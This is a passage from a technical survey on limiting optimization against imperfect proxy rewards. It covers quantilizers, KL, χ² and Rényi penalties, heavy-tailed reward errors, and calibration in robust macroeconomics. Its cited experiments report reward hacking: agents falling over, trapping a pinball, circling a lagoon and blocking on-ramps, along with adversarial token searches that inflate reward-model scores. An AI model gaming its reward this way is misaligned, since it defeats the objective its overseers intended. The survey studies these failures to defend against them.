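Carey drops the assumption that every error is a cost. In his version an action may also have hidden upside, some value that the proxy misses, and k limits only the net average of costs minus upside. If no action has more than c points of hidden upside, a quantilizer guarantees

E_Q[U] − k/q − ((1 − q)/q) · c,

which rearranges to E_Q[U] − (k + c)/q + c. Apart from the constant at the end, this is the old formula with a budget of k + c. The worst case gives the full upside to actions the agent neglects, which makes room within the net average for larger costs on the actions it favours.

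Even a small upside greatly changes the best q and the guaranteed value. In the running example, where k = 0.047, allowing c = 0.15 raises the best q from 0.10 to 0.31 and cuts the guaranteed value from 1.28 to 0.65. With c = 1, which is one standard deviation of the proxy, the best q is 0.83 and the guaranteed value is 0.04, only slightly better than the −0.05 from imitation.

Defining the budget differently avoids this. If k limits the average size of the error, whether the proxy overrates or underrates an action, upside can't offset hidden costs because it also uses up the budget. Taylor proved that a quantilizer is still the best choice under that assumption, according to Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023). However, this definition requires a larger k. Taylor had already noted, in MIRI's summary, that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend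 to be either very good or very bad. Suppose each base action has a hidden effect of plus or minus 10 points with even odds. The effects average zero, but their average size is 10, and no sensible q is far from 1 with a budget that large.

Quantilization doesn't help in Carey's other two cases. In one, no action hides a cost of more than c points, but the hidden upside has no limit. Full optimization then guarantees the top proxy score minus c, imitation guarantees the average base score minus k, and the better of the two is at least as good as every quantilizer between them. Any policy other than γ can be treated as imitating γ with some probability and otherwise following a second policy that omits at least one base action. The worst case puts the full cost c on every action the second policy takes and hides enough upside on the omitted action to satisfy the constraint on the net average.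 The guarantee is then at best a weighted average of the two extremes. For the two suppliers, full optimization guarantees 3 − c and imitation guarantees 2.1 − k, so with k = 0.05 the agent should optimize fully if c is below 0.95 and imitate otherwise.

In the remaining case, errors have no limit in either direction, and only imitation gives any guarantee. Which case applies depends on the task, and it matters as much as the value of k. Quantilization suits tasks where the designer can say that an outcome is unlikely to be much better than its proxy score. That is plausible for filling purchase orders, but much less plausible for open-ended work with widespread side effects.

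Carey also warns about agents that add a proxy score to a score for resembling the demonstrations and then pick the single action with the highest total. With a continuous range of actions, any single action has probability zero under γ, so the ratio and the possible loss are both infinite. The KL rule avoids this only because it spreads its choices over a distribution, so an implementation that always takes the most likely action loses that protection.

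### Carey's three tests

Besides the car between two hills, Carey built two harder problems. In the first, the true objective rewards a simulated one-legged robot for staying up and moving forward, while the proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle, averaged over the run. In the second, an agent plays the Atari game Video Pinball. The proxy is the game's score, and the true objective is that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers. Human players again supplied the base distributions, with 3,835 runs for the robot and 380 for pinball.

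A quantilizer here was a neural network trained to copy the human runs with the highest proxy scores, and an imitator was the same network trained on all the human runs. The methods section gives q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each value.

Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy got high proxy scores and low true scores on all three tasks. The robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the robot task, with q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there, and on the car and pinball tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the reinforcement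 learners are the only baseline it beat on all three.

The results don't match the theorems either. The guarantee applies only to pinball, the only one of the three tasks where hidden upside is impossible, yet quantilization did best on the robot. This is probably because lean and true performance were correlated in the human runs, so the top runs by proxy were also good runs. Quantilization may have failed on pinball because the top 1% of 380 runs is about four games, which is very little for a network to learn from. Even the proxy score showed no clear trend there as q fell. Carey points out that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer with access to γ, whereas these networks approximated one from samples.

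These experiments therefore show that limiting optimization can avoid the failures of full optimization. They don't test the rule that derives q from k.

### Counting corrupted states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, derive a cutoff from a different budget, the share of states in which the reward signal is wrong. Their agent moves between states with rewards from 0 to 1, and at most a fraction ε of the states are corrupt, meaning the reward observed there may be false. They considered assuming instead that the observed reward is never off by more than a small amount, but rejected this because all their motivating examples violate it. For instance, a boat-racing agent that circles in a lagoon hitting the same targets collects high reward while making no progress in the race.

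Their quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks at random among those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. The analysis also needs good states to be plentiful, so that at most a fraction δ of states have true reward below δ, whatever δ is. At least 1 − δ of the states then pass the cutoff. In the worst case all the corrupt states are among them and are worth nothing, and the others are worth exactly δ. The average true reward is at least

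δ · (1 − ε/(1 − δ)),

which is largest at δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the cutoff is 0.968 and the agent loses at most about 0.06 of the maximum reward.

The hidden-cost rule gives nearly the same answer as the rule from Everitt and colleagues. Suppose observed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and γ chooses states uniformly. A corrupt state hides a cost of at most 1, so k is at most ε, and the hidden-cost rule gives q = √(2k). For ε = 0.1%, the agent samples from the top 4.5% of states with a guarantee of 0.955, compared with the top 3.2% and 0.94 under their rule. The results differ slightly because Everitt and colleagues credit every state that passes with only the cutoff reward. Under either rule, if four times as many states are corrupt, the agent samples from twice the share of states.

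Randomizing helps because false rewards tend to occur in the states an optimizer would choose. The same paper points out that randomizing would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

The paper also includes an example that bears on the choice of γ. One action leads to a safe state with reward just under 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an apparent reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A soft-max agent, which picks actions with probability proportional to an exponential of their estimated value, ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time if there are many actions. An agent that quantilizes over states goes to each state half the time. But soft-max is the KL rule with a uniform base distribution over actions, and a quantilizer with the same base would also go to the corrupt state nearly every time. The improvement comes from a γ that weights the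 two states evenly, and no choice of λ or q would have produced it.

### Setting q from a measure of reliability

Designers usually choose q by deciding how much hidden cost they would tolerate and calculating q from that limit. Gillen objects that they don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much, and proposes instead measuring how reliable the proxy is on ordinary actions and using that to set q.

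The proxy gives each policy a probability distribution over its possible values, instead of a single score. Its error on a policy is the negative logarithm of the probability density it gives to the true value, so a proxy that is confident and wrong has a large error. A generalization bound, which is an upper limit on a model's average error on data like its training data, limits the average of this error under γ. If we add a constant so that the error is never negative, Taylor's inequality applies, and the average error of a policy within the 1/q cap is at most 1/q times the average under γ. The ambiguity set contains every possible true objective that satisfies the generalization bound, and the agent takes the maxmin policy over this set.

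With this kind of bound, the best policy is often a quantilizer. In Gillen's toy example, however, the best policy leaves out the highest-scoring policies when their estimates are too noisy, which a quantilizer never does.

The simplest way to get the bound is to have people judge the true value of a held-out set of base actions, which amounts to an audit. Theoretical bounds need no such set but tend to be loose. Gillen cites one that limits a digit classifier's error to about 16% when its estimated true error is 1.8%, and on that basis gives the toy example a made-up bound more than ten times the actual loss. In the running example, a designer whose true budget is 0.0047 but whose bound is ten times that would use q = 0.10 when about 0.014 is best, and would guarantee 1.71 instead of 2.21. That loss is tolerable for a tenfold error, provided the bound is too high rather than too low.

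Gillen also relates q to Vanessa Kosoy's proposed measure of intelligence, the negative logarithm of the share of random policies that would do better than the agent. By this measure, a 0.001-quantilizer of human behaviour is roughly as capable as the best person in a thousand, though Gillen advises against relying on the comparison.

In the discussion under the post, one reader worried that people would always be tempted to let the agent optimize slightly harder, and that each step would look harmless until one did harm. Gillen agreed, but thought people would be less inclined to change a calculated q than one set by hand. Another reader pointed out that almost any way of restraining an agent is optimal for some ambiguity set. Being a maxmin rule is therefore no reason to prefer quantilization. The designer has to judge whether the proxy's errors resemble those in quantilization's ambiguity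 set.

### Best-of-n sampling

Few designers can list and rank every action in the base distribution γ, but many can sample from it. A common shortcut is to draw n samples and keep the one with the highest proxy score. This makes an action n · (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as under γ, where s is the fraction of γ that scores higher than the action. The factor is never more than n, so best-of-n has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and Taylor's guarantee applies to it.

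In the running example, however, best-of-10 has an average score of 1.54, lower than the 0.1-quantilizer's 1.755, because about 35% of the time all ten samples fall outside the top tenth of γ and the agent has to use a lower-scoring one. With a hidden-cost budget of 0.047, the best n is 10 or 11, and the guarantee is 1.07, compared with 1.28 for the quantilizer.

Under a KL penalty, however, best-of-10 has a higher penalized score than the quantilizer once λ is above 0.24, because it is 1.40 nats from γ and the quantilizer is 2.30 nats away. Best-of-n is a compromise between the quantilizer and the tilted distribution. It has the quantilizer's cap, but its weights rise gradually, as a tilted distribution's do, and reach the cap only for the very best actions.

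Scoring more samples narrows the gap. If the agent draws 20 and picks at random from the top two, the cap is still 10 and the average score rises to 1.64. Picking from the top ten of 100 gives about 1.73. When q is very small, the agent has to score many samples, on the order of 1/q, to have even one candidate from the top fraction.

### Many choices in a row

All of this applies to a single choice. An agent that quantilizes T separate choices can make a sequence of actions up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as it was under γ. Even q = 0.9, which barely restricts a single choice, gives a factor of up to about 38,000 after a hundred choices.

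The purchasing agent with q = 0.1 always buys from the new supplier, and the cap of 10 holds for any one order. But suppose the usual supplier goes out of business if 20 orders in a row go to the new one. Human buyers use the new supplier a tenth of the time, so they would cause this by chance once in 10²⁰ runs of 20 orders, while the agent causes it every time. An auditor checking the orders one by one would find no hidden cost in any of them.

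If each hidden cost belongs to a single choice and the costs add up, their total is at most 1/q times the total under γ. An agent can avoid relying on this assumption by quantilizing over whole plans, so that the cap of 1/q applies to the full sequence, but it then gains much less proxy score. With a hundred independent choices, each like the running example, separate 0.1-quantilizers gain 175 proxy points in total. A single 0.1-quantilizer over plans gains about 17.6, because the total score of a random plan has a standard deviation of only 10.

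The difference in guaranteed value is even larger. Suppose each choice has a hidden-cost budget of 0.047, so the plan's budget is 4.7. If costs add up, quantilizing each choice separately guarantees 128 points. If they might come from combinations of choices, applying the rule for q to the whole plan gives q = 0.56 and a guarantee of about −1.4, which is better than imitation's −4.7 but too low to justify running the agent. Over a long task, the assumption about how costs combine therefore matters more than any plausible error in k.

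A middle course is to attach hidden costs to the states that the agent passes through. In this method, called quantilal control, the agent maximizes its average proxy score minus k times the largest factor by which it spends more time in any state than γ would. The constraints are linear in the time spent in each state, so standard linear programming can solve the problem. The solution is usually not a plain top fraction of states, because the states an agent can visit depend on how it gets to them. Quantilal control protects against harmful combinations of actions only if the description of the state records them. If the state includes the number of orders since the usual supplier last had one, the agent would avoid placing 20 in a row elsewhere, because γ almost never does that. If the state records only today's prices, the agent would bankrupt the supplier as before.

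Gillen suggests building a plan step by step, drawing each action from the plan-level distribution given the actions already chosen. This treats independent choices separately and linked ones together. But, as a reader of the post objected, it needs an exact breakdown of the plan distribution into steps, which is rarely available.

The main argument against the whole approach is the loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimization because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution and probably aren't worth the lost performance. This seems too pessimistic for single choices with a small k. At k = 0.01, the running example guarantees an improvement of nearly two standard deviations over the base distribution. But the hundred-choice calculation supports the objection for long tasks where the hidden cost may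 come from combinations of choices.

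## Correlated proxies and heavy-tailed errors

People usually judge a proxy by its correlation with the thing it stands for. That correlation doesn't directly give the KL penalty λ or the quantile size q, because λ depends on an exponential average of the reward errors and q depends on their mean. A bound based on a different divergence does use the correlation. The choice of divergence determines which statistic of the errors the designer has to measure, and some of these statistics don't exist when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows.

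### The correlation bound

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the way people pick proxies. A traffic engineer might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. In a simulator, self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed blocked the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The proxy was reasonable for ordinary driving, in which people hardly ever stop on a ramp for good. The paper therefore defines r as the correlation between U and V over actions drawn from the base distribution γ, which means r doesn't measure how U and V are related for actions that γ never takes.

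Their bound uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ²(π‖γ) = Σₐ (π(a) − γ(a))² / γ(a) = E_π[π(a)/γ(a)] − 1.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/γ, and χ² is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1, so χ² grows much faster when a policy takes actions that are very rare under γ. Every action a quantilizer can take has a ratio of 1/q (ignoring any action that straddles the cutoff), so the quantilizer's χ² is 1/q − 1.

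If U and V have correlation r under γ, then for any policy that takes only actions γ can take,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²(π‖γ))].

Both gains are relative to γ, and each is in standard deviations of its own score under γ.

The proof is short. Shift both scores so that they average zero under γ, and scale U to a standard deviation of 1. The units of V are arbitrary, so scale V to a standard deviation of r. The covariance of U and V is then r², and the variance of the error Δ = U − V is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Because Δ averages zero under γ,

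E_π[Δ] = Σₐ (π(a) − γ(a)) · Δ(a).

Each term is the product of √γ(a) · Δ(a) and (π(a) − γ(a))/√γ(a). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of such products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, which are 1 − r² and χ². The proxy therefore overrates the policy by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Subtracting this bound from the proxy gain gives a lower bound on the true gain, in units where V has standard deviation r. Dividing by r converts it to standard deviations of V.

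The bound depends on the errors only through their standard deviation, so the designer doesn't need to know how the largest errors are distributed, as long as the variance is finite.

### From r to q

In the running example, where U is standard normal under γ, the best q for a given r maximizes the right-hand side of the bound with χ² = 1/q − 1. The last column gives the gain the same quantilizer would have if U and V were jointly normal.

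| Correlation r | Best q | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.035 | 2.21 | 1.48 | 2.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.115 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 or less | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent for most proxies, justifies sampling from nothing narrower than the top fifth. Below about 0.60, no quantilizer is guaranteed to beat imitation. The KL rule still guarantees a small gain, because a light tilt changes γ gradually, whereas a quantilizer always cuts off abruptly. At r = 0.5, for instance, λ = 2.2 guarantees a gain of 0.08.

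The quantilizer does better than the KL rule when the proxy is better. At λ = 0.57, the KL rule's χ² is about 21, compared with 9 for the 0.1-quantilizer with the same average score. At a correlation of r = 0.9, the quantilizer's guarantee is 0.50 and the KL rule's is −0.25. The best λ for that correlation, 0.93, gives a guarantee of 0.48.

The jointly normal column shows how cautious the bound is. In that case, an action with proxy score U has an average true value of r · U, so shrinking q never lowers the true value, and the smallest possible q is best. At r = 0.9 and q = 0.01, the true gain would be 2.40, while the bound allows a loss of 1.86.

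Some of the gap comes from slack in the inequality. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case over all true objectives with correlation r. Writing g for the proxy gain, it is

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.9, the sharper formula raises the best q only from 0.20 to 0.21 and the guarantee from 0.59 to 0.64. Both formulas are positive under the same condition, g² > (1 − r²) · χ², so they guarantee a gain for the same policies and differ only in its size.

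The rest of the gap comes from how strange the worst case is. For the 0.2-quantilizer at r = 0.9, the worst true objective rises by about 1.3 standard deviations for each point of proxy score, drops by 1.5 at the score where the quantilizer starts sampling, and then continues rising. A correlation of 0.9 does not rule this out. A designer who can check that true value rises smoothly with the proxy around the cutoff could justify a smaller q, but that check requires evidence beyond the correlation.

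Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the bound can be useless. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which some policy improves both scores, but the bound is not positive for any policy.

### What happened in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, an insulin-dosing simulator, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and language-model training, where a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true objective. They compared KL with χ², applying each in two ways. One compares the probabilities of actions in each state, as language-model training does. The other compares occupancy, which is how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there.

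The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
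| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than the base policy. Whether the penalty compared occupancy or action probabilities mattered more than the choice of divergence. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the base policy, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action probabilities alone can't guarantee an improvement, whichever standard divergence it uses.

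The advantage of χ² over KL is less certain, and it was large only in the tomato grid. In language-model training the difference was 0.13, smaller than the 0.27 by which the KL results varied between runs. When the penalty compared only the states visited, KL had the better median in the traffic and pandemic tasks.

These experiments don't test the rule for setting the coefficient from r, either. In the theory, the coefficient on √χ² is √(1 − r²) standard deviations of the proxy, or 0.44 standard deviations at r = 0.9. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried multiples from 1 down to 0.01 (0.0001 for the language model) and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who can't observe V couldn't choose the coefficient that way. But Laidlaw and colleagues also found that χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, which would help a designer who has to guess.

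### Why no λ works when errors have heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the share of values above x falls more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x. When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, the allowance m(λ) is infinite at every λ, so the KL guarantee disappears. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows the consequences for a policy.

Suppose the proxy overrates one action by D points. A policy that takes this action with probability 5/D, and otherwise behaves like γ, has an average error of 5 points from that action. The next table shows how far this policy is from γ. In the power-law column, the action's frequency under γ is 1/D³, and in the exponential column it is exp(−3D), as in the earlier review of measured errors.

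| Error D | Probability under the policy | KL, power-law tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) | χ², power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 14.8 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.0095 | 15.0 | 250,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00014 | 15.0 | 25 million |

With an exponential tail, reaching an average error of 5 points takes about 15 nats of KL divergence, however the policy distributes its probability. A power-law tail lets the policy reach the same average with almost no KL divergence, by rarely taking an action whose error D is large enough. The KL divergence is roughly the probability of that action times the logarithm of the factor by which the policy raises that probability. As D grows, the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/D, while the logarithm grows very slowly.

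Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, some policy has an average as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. Raising λ doesn't help, since the penalty is λ times a number close to zero. A KL budget doesn't help either. If true value has light tails and the errors have heavy ones, the agent can get a very high proxy score while its true value is no better than the base distribution's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

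Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will always find such a policy, since many other kinds of policy also score highly. With a fixed λ, they think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow without limit, possibly along with true value. They are more pessimistic about training to a fixed KL target, because once the average score is very high, an agent with a limited KL budget raises its score more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

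The KL penalty can be unsafe even when the proxy's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value grows without limit as λ falls if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound. They also give an example without independence. True value is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except on actions with true value between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with variance 4. The noise averages zero at every level of true value. Yet the highest proxy scores come mostly from mediocre actions with large positive noise, and as an agent selects for higher proxy scores, its average true value falls back to zero. The correlation between proxy and true value in this example is about 0.52, and at that value the bound gives no positive guarantee for any quantilizer.

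### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, which are the networks that supply U in language-model training. One was a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

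The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because they had heavier tails than a normal distribution and one outlier that could belong to a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's texts, because those texts are closer to a realistic base distribution than random tokens are.

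Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method that attackers use to break safety training. The best sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.026 points. That gain is too small to make the trick in the table above worthwhile in these models.

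This evidence is encouraging but limited. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It also measured the tail of U, while the theorems depend on the tail of Δ. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed U suggests light-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed errors would have to be cancelled by a heavy tail in V. That reasoning works for errors caused by an extremely high proxy score. But an ordinary score on a disastrous answer is also a very large error, because V is so low, and the distribution of scores doesn't reveal it.

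Because of the same distinction, clipping the proxy at some maximum is only a partial remedy. It prevents infinite scores but does nothing about an action with a moderate score and a terrible true value. Kwa and colleagues add that clipping can introduce errors of its own. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to distinguish huge gains or losses from those at the clipping limit.

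Over-optimization also occurs in experiments with reward models whose tails look light, and true value falls. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between the errors and true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why language-model training succeeds with imperfect rewards.

### Penalties between KL and the quantilizer's cap

The last column of the power-law table suggests a remedy, because χ² rises steeply for the policies that KL barely notices. The two belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which have an order α:

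D_α(π‖γ) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_γ[(π(a)/γ(a))^α].

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio π/γ. For a quantilizer, it is ln(1/q) at every order.

Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz, shows what each order requires. With s = α/(α − 1),

E_π[|Δ|] ≤ exp(D_α(π‖γ)/s) · (E_γ[|Δ|^s])^(1/s).

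The designer needs the average of |Δ| raised to the power s, and this average has to be finite. If the share of errors above D falls like 1/Dᵇ, it is finite when b is greater than s:

| Limit on the policy | Order α | What the designer must know about the errors | Power-law tails it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | exponential average | none |
| Rényi | 1.5 | average of the cubed size | b above 3 |
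| χ² | 2 | standard deviation | b above 2 |
| Largest ratio | infinite | average size | b above 1 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a bound for every α above 1 under a different assumption. They require the proxy scores, measured from their average under γ, to satisfy

E_γ[exp(|score/C|^θ)] ≤ 2

for some scale C and some θ above zero. If θ is below 1 the tail can be heavy in the sense of Kwa and colleagues, though power laws fail the condition for every θ. Any policy's average score then exceeds the base average by at most

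C · (2^(1/θ) · [D_α(π‖γ) + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends only on α and θ. So a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the proxy can be inflated, which no KL budget does.

The theorem bounds the proxy score, not true value. The same inequality applies to reward errors if the designer assumes that their tails satisfy the condition, but the constants are too large for setting a budget. With θ = 0.5 and α = 2, the limit on the error is at least 8.9C even for a policy identical to γ. For the 0.1-quantilizer, the limit is at least 54C. The same tail assumption implies a standard deviation of at most 2.2C, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives a much lower limit of 6.6C. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a finite limit exists, including for α close to 1, and that this limit grows slowly at large divergences.

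The policy that maximizes the average proxy score within a Rényi budget gives no probability to actions below a cutoff t and weights actions above it in proportion to (U − t)^(1/(α − 1)). Zhang and colleagues also derive this form. At very large α the exponent is close to zero, so all actions above the cutoff have nearly the same weight and the policy is close to a quantilizer. At α = 2 the weight rises linearly with U. In the running example with r = 0.9, a linear policy with a cutoff of 0.45 has a guaranteed true gain of 0.72 under the correlation bound, compared with 0.59 for the best quantilizer. However, it lacks the quantilizer's cap on each action's probability.

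Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the proxy a heavy tail by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, and used the score from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true value. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and then levelled off.

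The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the coefficient was 1 in every run. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order α rises, so the same coefficient is a heavier penalty at higher orders. A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might also have prevented the collapse. The transformation preserves the ranking of actions, so it wouldn't have affected a quantilizer.

In another experiment, the heavy tail came from the agent. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to search for token sequences that a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores too highly. Such attacks can find nonsense with very high scores. With the KL penalty, the agent's rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate reward model's score for the same text rose and then fell. With orders 2 and 4, the two scores rose together and levelled off. The heavy tail appeared in the trained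 agent's outputs, while the theorems concern the tail under γ, so the experiment doesn't contradict the finding that reward models look light-tailed on ordinary text. But it shows that optimization can reach scores that ordinary sampling would miss.

### Hidden costs with heavy tails

The hidden-cost guarantee, k/q, is the case of infinite α, and its proof uses only the average cost under γ. Suppose the proxy overrates 0.2% of base actions by more than 1 point, and errors a hundred times larger are a thousand times rarer. This is a power law with b = 1.5. If it holds down to the smallest errors, about 0.016 points, the average hidden cost is 0.048 points.

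These errors have infinite variance, so the correlation bound gives no finite limit, and no λ has a guarantee. The 0.1-quantilizer still misses at most 0.48 points of cost on average. If the designer also trusts the power law, that limit falls to k · q^(−2/3), or 0.22 points. This is the average error in the worst case, when the top tenth by proxy score is exactly the tenth with the largest errors.

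This protection depends on keeping q well above zero. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that picks at random among actions whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which is a quantilizer with the cutoff stated as a score. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's average true value falls back to the base average as the threshold rises, because almost all the remaining actions score highly because of large errors.

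Heavy tails also make k harder to measure, even though it is finite. With b = 1.5, a tenth of the average hidden cost comes from errors that occur less than once in a thousand base actions. With b = 1.1, such errors account for more than half, and reviewing a few hundred actions would usually give a budget that is much too small.

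## Detection-error probabilities in robust macroeconomics

Macroeconomists who plan for the worst case also have to choose a radius, which sets how far the true model of the economy might be from their own. The modeling errors that would hurt most are often ones that decades of data can't confirm or rule out. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control theory from engineering into macroeconomics, therefore have the decision maker guard against models that the available data could not reliably distinguish from the one in use. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) presents the chance of confusing two models as a way to judge how much robustness is plausible.

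### An opponent who changes the model

The decision maker has an approximating model p, a probability distribution over what the economy will do, and regards it as good but not exact. After the decision maker chooses a policy, an imagined opponent replaces p with a worse model m and pays a price of θ for each nat of relative entropy between them. If Y is the payoff from the policy, its worst-case value is

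min over m of { E_m[Y] + θ · KL(m‖p) } = −θ · ln E_p[exp(−Y/θ)].

The opponent's best choice is m(x) = p(x) · exp(−Y(x)/θ)/Z. This is the KL rule's formula with a minus sign in the exponent, so bad outcomes become more likely instead of good ones.

The KL divergence here compares two models of the world, whereas the KL penalty compares two policies. Unlike a large λ, a large θ makes the decision maker less cautious, because it penalizes the opponent more for distorting the model. An infinite θ means complete trust in the model.

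### A price or a fixed radius

Economists call this arrangement multiplier preferences, because θ is fixed and the opponent chooses how much to distort the model. With constraint preferences, the opponent faces no penalty but must keep the distortion within a fixed limit of η nats. In any one decision problem, some value of θ gives the same worst-case model as a given η, and θ is then the Lagrange multiplier on the limit.

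A fixed θ implies different detection-error probabilities in different problems, just as a fixed λ implies different amounts of KL. With θ fixed, the opponent distorts the model more in problems where each nat of distortion does more damage.

Multiplier and constraint preferences also value the same worst case differently. Suppose the payoff is normal with standard deviation s. With penalty parameter θ, the opponent lowers the mean by s²/θ and incurs a penalty of s²/(2θ). Multiplier preferences add this penalty back to the decision maker's value, so doubt about the model lowers that value by only s²/(2θ). Constraint preferences add nothing back, so the same worst-case model lowers the value by the full s²/θ. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture that reworks a 2009 paper by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, finds the same factor of two when it calculates how much consumption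 people would give up to eliminate their doubts.

### The calibration

Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström (2006), in *Methods for Robust Control*, set out the usual procedure for choosing θ:

1. Pick a trial θ and solve for the robust policy and the opponent's worst-case model.
2. With that policy in place, simulate many samples of T observations from the approximating model, and as many from the worst-case model.
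3. For each sample, compute its likelihood under both models and pick the model with the higher one.
4. Find the share of samples from each model for which this test picks the wrong model. The average of the two shares is the detection-error probability.
5. If the average is below the chosen level, the worst-case model is too easy to detect, so raise θ. If it is above, lower θ. Repeat until it matches.

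An average error rate of 50% means the test does no better than a coin toss, and an average near zero means it is almost always right. T is usually the length of the historical record. The procedure is meant to find out how informative a record of that length would be, so it doesn't run the test on the real data.

Dennis and colleagues applied this to a central bank that distrusts its model of inflation and output. They chose a detection-error probability of 20% and simulated 1,000 samples of 200 quarters, which gave θ = 33.3. With that many samples, the estimated probability is typically within about a percentage point of the true one.

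Authors rarely justify the detection-error probability they use. QuantEcon uses 10% and calls it conservative. Dennis (2005), in *Robust Control with Commitment*, also uses 10%. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, do not recommend a single figure. With 200 quarters of data, they describe distortions with a detection-error probability of roughly 8% to 10% as difficult to detect, and one with a probability of 0.2% as easy to detect.

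### Consumption that follows a random walk

The simplest case in the 2009 paper requires no simulation. The logarithm of consumption grows each quarter by a constant μ plus a shock σε, where ε is standard normal, so shocks are permanent. The consumer cares about the discounted sum of log consumption, with a discount factor β just below 1.

Raising ε by one unit raises log consumption by σ in every later quarter, which adds σ/(1 − β) to the discounted sum. The opponent reweights the shocks by exp(−value/θ), and this shifts their mean from 0 to

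w = −σ/(θ(1 − β))

without changing their variance. The distortion costs w²/2 nats a quarter.

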